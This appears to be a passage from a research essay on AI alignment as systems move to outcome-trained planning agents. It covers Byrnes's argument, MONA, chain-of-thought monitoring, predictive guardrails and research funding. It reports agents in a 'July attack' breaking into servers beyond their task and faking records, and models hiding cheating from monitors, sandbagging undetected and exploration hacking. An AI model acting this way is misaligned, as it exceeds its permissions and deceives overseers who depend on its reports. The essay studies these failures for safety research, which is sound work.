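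Another argument is that reasoning models are safer, because a small network that writes out its working may match a much larger one that works everything out internally, and people can check the written working. This is persuasive if developers will reach the same level of ability either way, but weaker if the alternative is a less capable system, because outcome-based training helps make the higher level achievable.

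### Byrnes's estimate of 99%

Byrnes agrees with Demski about the direction of the shift but thinks language models have not moved far. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes 99% of the skilled behaviour of current language models to imitation. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof, using probabilities he describes as a guess. The last column gives each increase in bits, calculated as its base-2 logarithm.

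| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After outcome-based training | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the bits in this example, but that percentage depends heavily on the starting probability, which has little to do with how the finished model behaves. By this measure, outcome-based training will nearly always look minor, even when it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

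Byrnes explains how a small amount of outcome-based training could make a pretrained model more dangerous. He divides the model's behaviour into three kinds: decent behaviour that stays decent, decent behaviour that turns treacherous when an opportunity comes, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. Suppose the shares are 57%, 3% and 40%. Training on human approval removes the third kind but keeps the other two, because they look the same until an opportunity comes. Their shares become 95% and 5%. Outcome-based training then rewards whatever succeeds. If treacherous behaviour succeeds twice as often, each round of selection halves the ratio of decent to treacherous behaviour. The ratio starts at 19 to 1 and falls to about 0.6 to 1 after five rounds, when 63% of the behaviour is treacherous.

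These numbers are only an illustration, but Byrnes thinks the effect is real. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He describes an exchange rate between competence gained and decency lost. Fixing faulty training tasks would improve the rate, but he doesn't know whether the loss can be eliminated. He also accepts that imitation may stop being the main source of ability if outcome-based training grows enough, and says people should then worry more about deception. So his disagreement with Demski about current models is mostly about how much has changed.

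In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes named three results that would surprise him:

- He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model on outcomes from random weights, and got a system that was not ruthless.
- He would "probably" be confused by a model that was not ruthless even though outcome-based training had made its reasoning unrecognisable in any language.
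- He would "maybe" be confused if trained models produced results that their base models had almost no chance of producing (he suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰), however clever the sampling.

He adds that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. Only the last result bears directly on where ability comes from, and that condition is hard to meet. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of getting 2,200 steps right in a row. Those odds alone don't meet the condition, because a good enough sampler could check each step and redo the bad ones, which would let the base model finish the task fairly easily. A more practical test would give a base model and its outcome-trained version the same tools, sampler and computing budget on long tasks. If the trained version usually succeeded and the base model practically never did, outcome-based training would be supplying much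 of the ability in any sense that matters to users.

### Either way, ruthless

Byrnes's main argument is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. The argument doesn't depend on how much outcome-based training has changed today's models.

1. An AI that invents new sciences or builds companies on its own is not acting at random, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions.
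2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled people. The other is consequentialism, which here means having preferences about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them.
3. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people have already worked out, so superintelligence requires consequentialism.
4. Either language models keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence, or somebody modifies language models to draw fully on consequentialism.
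5. A system that searches for whatever fulfils its preferences is ruthless unless its designers know how to prevent it, and so far nobody does.

He uses "ruthless" to mean that the system would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether people lived or died. He expects the other kind of AI to reach superintelligence first. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach it, whatever developers add through outcome-based training or surrounding software, but he says he could be wrong and wants others to plan for that case. He cites the human brain as evidence that something better is possible, since it invented farming, science and computers with no outside help.

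Byrnes supports the third step with a thought experiment. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would build up new sciences as humanity did. He thinks they would fail. To succeed, they would have to keep updating their weights, because no amount of notes can replace deep familiarity with a new field. He compares this to people who have never seen linear algebra trying to invent it in one-hour shifts, passing notes to their successors. The models would also need a way to decide which new ideas to keep at each update. Mistakes would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, while keeping whatever worked would mean learning from consequences, and the influence of human text would fade.

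### Can human-like goals survive?

In the most important reply, commenters accept that language models may become consequentialists but argue that they might still pursue human-like goals, because developers build them on human imitation. A good scientist or entrepreneur, for example, plans hard for results and still has scruples. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values, would keep future systems decent if developers continued it alongside everything else. The commenter also pointed out that people learn in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

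Byrnes doubts that such values would survive unlimited learning. A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose each update replaces a fraction r of whatever shapes the system's behaviour. After n updates, the share that still comes from pretraining is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1%, this falls to 0.7% after 500 updates, which is the dilution that Byrnes describes. Now suppose a fraction w of every update is character training. The share that comes from pretraining and character training together is

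(1 − r)ⁿ + w × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

and it never falls below w. With w = 10%, a tenth of the influence remains however long the process runs. The commenter is therefore right that dilution to nothing is avoidable. But the other 90% would still select for results, and a system might learn to show good character only when somebody is checking. Influence doesn't add up this neatly in a real network, so only experiments can show whether a given amount of character training is enough.

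The work on reward hacking gives the commenters limited support. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general only when they did so without permission. Selection for results therefore doesn't determine a model's character by itself, because the context of the training also matters. But these were short experiments on models already trained on a great deal of human text, and they can't show what would happen after the equivalent of centuries of further learning.

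Other commenters asked why there should be only two explanations for impressive feats. People also learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an obvious pursuit of goals. A model could also think for a long time, keep its best work and train on that. Byrnes replied that errors would build up over many rounds of such training. He added that if a third route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reason to doubt a third route, but it is far from proof, especially since Byrnes himself expects a breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

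Current systems that go beyond known results fit Byrnes's picture in one respect. AlphaProof and h1 can explore new mathematics without accumulating mistakes because Lean checks whether their proofs are valid, and Byrnes says open-ended learning needs an outside standard of this kind. But Lean only checks proofs, and Byrnes does not object to ruthless systems that play chess or design chips.

Humans are a counterexample to the last step of Byrnes's argument, since they plan for results and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts. He thinks AI designers could probably build something similar, but that nobody knows how. He therefore predicts ruthlessness on the condition that designers use only the methods available today.

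In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks no language model will ever write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A language model that did this would refute his claim about their limits. To refute the whole either/or, it would also have to behave decently when it could profit from cheating and had no reason to think anyone was watching.

### Herd's gradual path

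Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain, thinks the gap between language models and more dangerous agents will probably close step by step. He puts the chance that the first AI capable of taking control from humanity will be an extended language model at 50% to 90%. He expects developers to add abilities that these models still lack compared with people, including lasting memory, the ability to notice their own uncertainty and errors, and executive control, which is the ability to keep track of plans and subgoals over a long task.

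On this view, no date or single component marks the start of the shift. A system becomes more like a planning agent each time a developer improves its memory or its ability to correct itself. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view well, because better handling of memory raised Astra's score by 36 points or more without retraining. So does h1, which keeps a summary of what it has proved and what went wrong. The July agents turned a software service into a shared memory and used it to divide up the work.

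Herd's past predictions are a reason for some caution about timing. In 2023 he expected simple programs that gave language models a memory and a list of goals, such as AutoGPT, to become useful quickly, and they did not. But he was right that long written reasoning would be an important step.

His forecast would look wrong if better memory and self-correction stopped helping on work that takes weeks, or if a system without a language model at its core overtook language models with these additions. He thinks the second outcome is plausible. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear endings, so success there doesn't show that the same additions will be enough for open-ended work.

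### LeCun's dead end

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the question, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models. In a lecture in April 2026, he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

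Language models can already predict the results of actions in environments made of text. WebDreamer used one this way in 2024, and the Qwen team released Qwen-AgentWorld two months after the lecture. When its combined model wrote down predictions of what would happen next, they were right 78% of the time. The lack of such predictions is no longer a fundamental limit of language models, though LeCun could still say that most agents in use don't make them before they act.

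LeCun's claim about the physical world is harder to dismiss. He accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he also grants that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but calls them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He says this is why there are still no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Qwen-AgentWorld doesn't test this claim, because it predicts a text description of a screen, not the image. If a robot built around a language model learned new household tasks from raw video just as well as one built around a JEPA-style planner, that would be strong evidence against him.

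LeCun and Byrnes both expect something other than language models to reach human-level intelligence, and they expect it to plan with a world model. They disagree about whether it would be safe. Byrnes argues that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem, while LeCun says he isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

He takes the same relaxed view of the July attack. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the fault lay with badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The sandboxes did fail, but the agents' instructions ruled out any method except the specified vulnerability, and many agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. His description fits OpenAI's scorer better than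 the instructions, since the scorer accepted a flag however an agent had obtained it. The attack is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that agents can't predict the outcome of their actions, since these agents predicted that someone would check their records and so faked them.

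## Which alignment methods carry over to hybrid systems

An alignment method can act on the score that training maximises, the reasoning a model writes out, the predictions it makes, or the behaviour of the whole system. A hybrid system has more parts than a plain language model, so researchers have more places to intervene. But it may lack something that a method relies on, such as readable reasoning or habits copied from people.

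### Better rewards and training tasks

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means noticing a bad behaviour and changing the reward or the task so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. In the earlier example, 30% of training tasks were impossible, and a model averaged 48% by thinking about the scorer but 42% by thinking about the task. If the developer gives full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and a model that thinks about the task does this for half of the impossible ones, its average rises to 42% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%, so training now favours thinking about the task. However, the developer has to know which tasks are impossible, or the model can get full marks by calling hard tasks impossible.

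OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes improvements to GPT-6 Astra's training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on its own model. It had also made several changes at once, so the figure can't show how much the better grading contributed.

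Patching works only if somebody notices the behaviour. The developer must also find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and apply it before the agent does serious harm. In the July incident, OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity six days after Hugging Face shut out the last agents.

### MONA: training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that does not depend on noticing the bad behaviour. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i gets credit for everything that follows:

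rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

With MONA, it gets credit only for

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, and makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training only encourages steps that look useful to the overseer in advance.

One of the team's three experiments, Camera Dropbox, is a version of Armstrong's robot grid in which the robot can push in two boxes instead of one if it blocks the camera first. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 5 steps, it scores 0.95, and if the blocking route takes 15, it scores 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking. With MONA, the extra point comes too late to count towards the decision to block, and the overseer sees no use in blocking.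 *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original team's released data. A network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A rater checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its reward rose, while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later score. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward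 but better programs.

In the other, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor detected almost no mentions of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. With MONA training, the model got about the best score possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

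MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks. An agent trained with it could still learn to submit a flag it had calculated, as the July agents could have done. But training wouldn't reward it for breaking into a server to prepare a later cheat, unless the overseer approved of the break-in.

The overseer's forecast must also not depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of the rewritten text on the decision that a frozen model made from it. The agent learned to influence the frozen model, and the hacking returned. This counts against having a learned world model, such as the simulator Qwen-AgentWorld, play out the rest of the task and using the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank this among the least safe options because the agent would again learn whatever succeeds, even if nobody understands why it works.

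MONA only constrains training, which leaves a further gap for hybrid systems. If a separate program searches many steps ahead for the best outcome while the system is in use, it can find a hack that training never rewarded. A designer could limit the search in the same way that MONA limits training. WebDreamer usually looks only one action ahead, which is already close to this.

### What MONA costs

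An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to learn a good move that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder.

They also prove a lower limit on performance. Let V(s) be the total reward that an expert can expect from state s, and let the overseer's approval be the expected V of the next state. MONA then picks the action a that maximises

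r(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

The expert's own action is one of the options, and the expression equals V(s) for that action. MONA's choice is therefore at least as good in every state, and a standard theorem shows that the agent's total reward is at least as high as the expert's. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and an overseer who knows the expert's prospects exactly.

Real overseers are less accurate than the perfect approval used in Camera Dropbox. Heath replaced that approval with classifiers that had learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Too little training may explain the failure, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely does anything useful also has little chance to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether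 learned approval is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify its drawbacks. That position is harder to defend for agents that can break into a company's production servers.

### Reading the written reasoning

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. To carry an intermediate result through a long piece of reasoning, it usually has to write the result down, where a person or another model can read it. A monitor may then catch a harmful plan before the agent acts on it, and investigators can later reconstruct what happened, as they did in July. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote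 the paper, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is fragile partly because developers may be tempted to train against the monitor. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalising a reasoning model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed it in its written reasoning. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

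Simple selection can produce this effect. Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts are honest and succeed 40% of the time, 9% cheat openly in the reasoning, and 1% cheat without any sign of it there. Cheating always succeeds. Each round of training multiplies every share by its average score, then rescales the shares to total 100%. If the monitor cancels the score for open cheating, 52% of attempts after five rounds are silent cheating, which the monitor can't detect. If the monitor leaves scores unchanged, 92% of attempts after five rounds are cheating, but nine tenths of that cheating is visible in the reasoning, so the developer can stop training and fix the tasks.

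A model can also leave things out of its writing without such a penalty. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality without openly mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be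 limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, and the company reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

Changes in architecture could weaken monitoring further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

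Reading a hybrid system's reasoning therefore helps only if the system plans in text, which planners like V-JEPA 2-AC do not do.

### Checking a system's predictions

When a system makes explicit predictions, researchers can inspect its forecasts of what people will do and compare them with what happens. With the robot that blocks the stop button, a researcher could set the probability of a press to zero in its world model and run the search again. The robot would then leave the button alone, which would show that it blocks the button only because it predicts that the person will press it.

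Published work does not yet seem to include a test like this on a hybrid system, but one study of a language world model comes fairly close. The Qwen team read 129 samples of *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s written reasoning from four domains. When the model simulates a search engine, it has the answer the agent is looking for. In its reasoning, it tracked what information the agent already had and kept the answer out of results for unrelated queries. A world model's expectations about another party can therefore appear in readable text, at least in these curated examples.

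Researchers have done more to test world models that predict images. *RolloutFaith* (2026) cites tests of whether a model's predictions show the commanded action, and whether an intervention has the same effect in real and imagined sequences. Its own method changes an internal representation once and measures how later predictions change. These tests cover objects and actions but not the people who oversee a system.

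*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to forecast whether an agent's next action will cause harm. For example, an agent might change a computer's main Python installation to get a project running, and break other software that depends on the old version. The system predicts the short-term and long-term effects of each action, compares them with written safety policies, and sends risky actions back to the agent with advice. With this check, an agent based on GPT-4o complied with the policies on 99% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 87%, and on 97.6% in another, up from 54.8%. It also completed more tasks. But on the tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied 93.2% of the time without any check, so these tasks are a weak test of whether predicting long-term effects helps.

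*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, had less encouraging results. It tested four agents with no predictions, with predictions they could request but were free to ignore, and with a compulsory check that blocked risky actions. The table gives results for digital office work, with all scores out of 100. The safety score measures how well an agent keeps within its limits on tools, files and information.

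| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional | Safety, compulsory | Task completion, no predictions | Task completion, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer here but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, it lowered the share completed with confirmed safety for three of the four agents.

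Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. When they gave the Qwen agent irrelevant text instead of the real explanations, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1, but task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that does little has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score isn't evidence that the predictions were good.

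The forecasts also missed many risks, especially further ahead. Overall accuracy can hide this, because if 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all the risky ones. Even correct forecasts were not enough. When the researchers first ran each action in a sandbox to see its real effect, the Qwen agent still broke rules later in the task.

How much we can learn from checking a hybrid system's predictions depends on the system's design. In WebDreamer, the predictions determine which action is chosen. But an agent that only reads a forecast may ignore it, or use it as support for an action it would have taken anyway.

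### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

Some alignment researchers argue that work on language models would still be useful if the first AI able to take control from people were a different kind of system, such as one that learned to pursue goals before it learned much about the world. The argument assumes that this AI is at least as capable as today's language models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

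Much of the research could transfer directly. Behavioural tests need only a system's inputs and outputs, so developers could run tests for dangerous abilities or deception with few changes. Many interpretability methods look for the small set of internal features that are active on a given task. Any general system probably needs only a little of its knowledge at a time, so these methods may work on it too. In support of this, researchers found and changed plans in a Sokoban-playing network trained without text. Researchers could also repeat experiments on hybrid systems, for example by giving them training tasks they can cheat on and checking whether they then misbehave elsewhere. MONA has already worked on both language models and a small network in a grid world.

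The research could also help indirectly, because language models will probably help to build the systems that come next. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or steer the new system towards its own goals, while a trustworthy one could monitor the new system and help people study it, as GPT-5.6 Sol helped to investigate the July attack. Besides not scheming, a trustworthy model has to try hard on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and admit when it has failed.

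The same argument comes with three reservations. First, research on the chain of thought would transfer poorly to a system that doesn't reason in text. Second, results may mean something different in a system that generalises differently. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another kind of AI, and misbehaviour that researchers deliberately train into that AI might not resemble what would arise on its own. Third, better-aligned language models may be more useful for building powerful successors, which could then arrive sooner.

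These reservations matter less for hybrid systems that keep a language model at their core, though that model may or may not continue to shape their behaviour.

### If friendliness comes from imitation

Byrnes thinks that current models are mostly friendly because they imitate people, and that this friendliness would disappear in an AI that got its abilities another way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, his example is watching someone queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue without already wanting some. Byrnes expects an AI that learns from rewards to treat human kindness in the same way, as a fact about how people behave.

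If he is right, the methods most at risk are those that select among behaviours learned in pretraining. Character training and written instructions work well on today's models because those models have already learned what people mean by words such as "honest". An AI that had learned only from rewards would have no pretrained behaviours to select from.

Reward design would still apply, but it would be much harder. Byrnes points out that developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, and that reinforcement learning exploits whatever the code leaves out. One program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Camera Dropbox shows that MONA doesn't depend on imitation either. But Byrnes is concerned with an AI that invents new sciences. Its overseers often couldn't tell which steps were useful, so they would have to reject many good steps or approve steps they didn't understand.

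Developers could still run behavioural tests, but a pass would mean less. After a pass, the odds that a system is decent and not treacherous are

earlier odds × P(pass | decent) / P(pass | treacherous)

Suppose a decent system always passes, and a treacherous one passes 95% of the time because it recognises most tests. A pass then raises the odds that a system is decent by only about 5%, though a failure would still be a clear warning. Someone who starts at 19 to 1 in favour of decency, as in Byrnes's illustration of a model trained on human approval, ends at 20 to 1. Someone who starts at 1 to 99, because the system has not acquired decency through imitation, ends at about 1 to 94. A friendly chatbot is reassuring mainly because of the starting odds, which Byrnes expects to be far worse for the AI he has in mind.

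Interpretability and checks on predictions carry over better, because researchers can use them to study how a system chooses its actions without assuming that it resembles a person. An AI with a separate world model might be easier to examine than a language model that plans inside its network. But researchers couldn't count on its predictions being in words, and they would have to work out again what its internal features mean.

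Byrnes also argues that using AIs to supervise other AIs is unlikely to help with the kind of system he expects. He disagrees with those who expect indirect transfer partly because they have different systems in mind. A trusted language model could plausibly oversee an AI about as capable as itself, but it would have much more trouble overseeing a superintelligence.

As developers increased outcome-based training of a hybrid system, character training might keep producing good results in ordinary conversations but have less and less influence on what the system did on long tasks. To notice this, they would have to test the system on long tasks where cheating would help it succeed and seems likely to go unnoticed.

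## When a hedge becomes a present research priority

The argument for treating research on planning agents as a present priority, and not only as a hedge, has five steps.

1. A hedge pays off only if the change it insures against happens, so its share of the budget should depend on how likely that change is.
2. Language-model systems already fail in ways that researchers expected of planning agents. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's coding tasks, and the July agents worked around an overseer they had imagined.
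3. Some research on planning agents addresses these failures as well as those of future planners.
4. That research pays off whether or not a full shift comes, and researchers can test it on systems in use.
5. Its share of the budget should therefore rise, even for someone whose forecast of a full shift has not changed.

The third step is the most doubtful. MONA fits it well, because the method prevented multi-step reward hacks in a robot grid and in a language model. But a theorem about how an agent with a known utility function treats its off switch may not apply to a language model whose goals nobody can write down. Work on such a theorem is still a hedge, and the July incident does not make that work more urgent.

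According to Tabitha Edith Lee's researcher page at Mila, the Canadian AI institute, a paper accepted by a machine learning journal in 2026 argues that the safety problems of today's AI agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades. This supports the third step, although an old problem may need a new solution when the agent is a large language model.

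### An illustrative allocation

A simple model shows how much difference the argument could make. All the numbers in it are invented.

A funder spends a share x of a budget on planning-agent research and the rest on ordinary language-model research. Let p be the chance of a full shift to planning agents, after which only planning-agent research is useful. Let h be the part of present risk that comes from planning-type failures, such as deceiving an overseer to get a higher score. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money spent on one kind of research adds the same amount of value. The funder wants to maximise

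p log x + (1 − p) × [h log x + (1 − h) log(1 − x)]

The total weight on log x is w = p + (1 − p)h, and the weight on log(1 − x) is 1 − w. At the best split, an extra dollar is worth the same in either place, so w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x). This gives x = w, or

best share = p + (1 − p)h

With p = 0.2 and h = 0, planning-agent research is purely a hedge and gets 20% of the budget. Raising h to 0.3 increases its share to 44%.

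| Chance of a full shift (p) | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% |

Someone who thinks a full shift has a 10% chance and h is 0.3 should spend more on planning-agent research than someone who thinks the chance is 20% and h is 0.1. If the right share is 44%, a funder who stays at 20% loses as much value as if 14% of the whole budget had disappeared.

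Ordinary language-model research may already meet part of the need. If it meets half, the best share falls from 44% to 22%. That is still more than double the original hedge, which the same overlap would have cut from 20% to 10%. If methods for language models transfer poorly to true planners, the overlap might apply only to present failures, and the share would be 20% + 12% = 32%.

The chance of a shift (p), the planning-type part of present risk (h) and the overlap are all guesses. The evidence on reward hacking shows that h is above zero, but not how large it is. Frequency is a poor guide to its size, since cheating on a coding test is common but does little harm, while the July attack did much more in one event. Around p = 0.2 and h = 0.3, raising h by 10 points adds 8 points to the best share, and raising p by 10 points adds 7.

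Logarithmic returns are also an assumption. If value grows with the square root of spending, the best share is 6% for h = 0 and 38% for h = 0.3, so the present failures matter even more. With logarithmic returns, being able to test research on real systems doesn't change the best share, because doubling the research's productivity only adds a constant to its value. With square-root returns, the same doubling would raise the share from 38% to 55%.

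The formula gives the best share for the whole field, not for each funder. Suppose the field spends $100 million, one funder controls $10 million of it, and the others put $8 million into planning-agent research. If the best share is 22%, the funder should put all $10 million there, since the total would be $18 million, still below the $22 million target.

### Where the effort goes now

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists about 800 links to work published in the year to the end of November 2025. Its compilers spent about two hours on each research agenda, their term for a group of projects with similar methods or aims. The table shows the agendas most relevant here and two of the largest for comparison.

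| Agenda | Subject | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting models through further training | 18 | Over 500 |
| Sparse coding | Features inside networks | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | Misspecified rewards and goals | 11 | 20–70 |
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training | 17 | 10–50 |
| Inoculation prompting | Training prompts that permit mild misbehaviour | 4 | No estimate |
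| Control | Getting safe work from models that may be misaligned | 22 | 5–50 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Checking outputs against a world model and a safety specification | 5 | 10–100 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of agents in general | 10 | No estimate |
| Corrigibility | Openness to correction and shutdown | 9 | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Rewards modelled on human social instincts | 6 | 1–5 |

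Research on reinforcement learning safety, emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting applies most directly to outcome-trained agents, though much of the work on emergent misalignment trains models to imitate bad examples instead of using rewards. Guaranteed-safe AI and brain-like AGI safety come closest to addressing explicit planners. The staff estimates are rough, and they can't be added up because the same people appear under several agendas. Byrnes, for example, appears under both brain-like AGI safety and reinforcement learning safety.

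The share of research that concerns planning agents depends on which topics we count. The review lists about 770 outputs outside its sections on individual companies. Eight agendas on planners or the theory of agents account for 7% of these outputs, and four on rewards and their side effects account for another 5%, or 11% in total after rounding. Adding control, chain-of-thought monitoring, and tests for autonomy, deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance brings the total to 22%.

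The narrow count classes much of the overlapping work as ordinary research, so its 11% is best compared with the model's 22%. The broad count includes much of that work, so its 22% is best compared with the model's 44%. Either way, planning-agent research has about half the share that the model gives for p = 0.2 and h = 0.3. With h = 0.1, the model gives 14% and 28%, which are close to the current shares.

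These percentages are a poor measure of effort. Iterative alignment has over 500 staff but only 18 listed outputs, presumably because most of this work happens inside companies that publish little of it. Individual entries also need checking, since one reader found three outputs in the same section whose titles appear to be invented.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also tags each agenda with the classic alignment problems it might help to solve. Twenty-nine agendas are tagged for goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and 24 for values that are hard to specify. Only 8 address instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Only 6 address the stop-button problem, the difficulty of keeping an agent open to shutdown, although it was central to the early theory.

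Funding is harder to trace. The review does not collate public funding figures, according to its *Methodology* page, but funding calls show what research funders want. In one call, the UK's AI Security Institute devotes a whole research area, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, to systems that learn from rewards. Another area, *Learning Theory*, includes misspecified rewards among the reasons that a model might do well in training and then act unsafely elsewhere.

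One of the institute's topics is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour. Outcome-based training is vulnerable to this because it can reinforce only the answers a model writes. AISI suggests training models to do this and then testing ways to detect it. For example, researchers could sample repeatedly from a trusted model to estimate how much a suspected model should have been able to discover.

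The institute also asks whether patching leaves behind the reward hacks that are hardest to catch, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question. Suppose 100 training tasks can be hacked, 90 in obvious ways and 10 in subtle ones. In each round of patching, the developer finds and fixes 80% of the remaining obvious hacks and 10% of the remaining subtle ones. Three rounds reduce the number of hackable tasks from 100 to about 8, but about 7 of those have subtle hacks, so a model that still learns to cheat will mostly learn to do it in ways the developer doesn't notice.

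### Who works on the agent?

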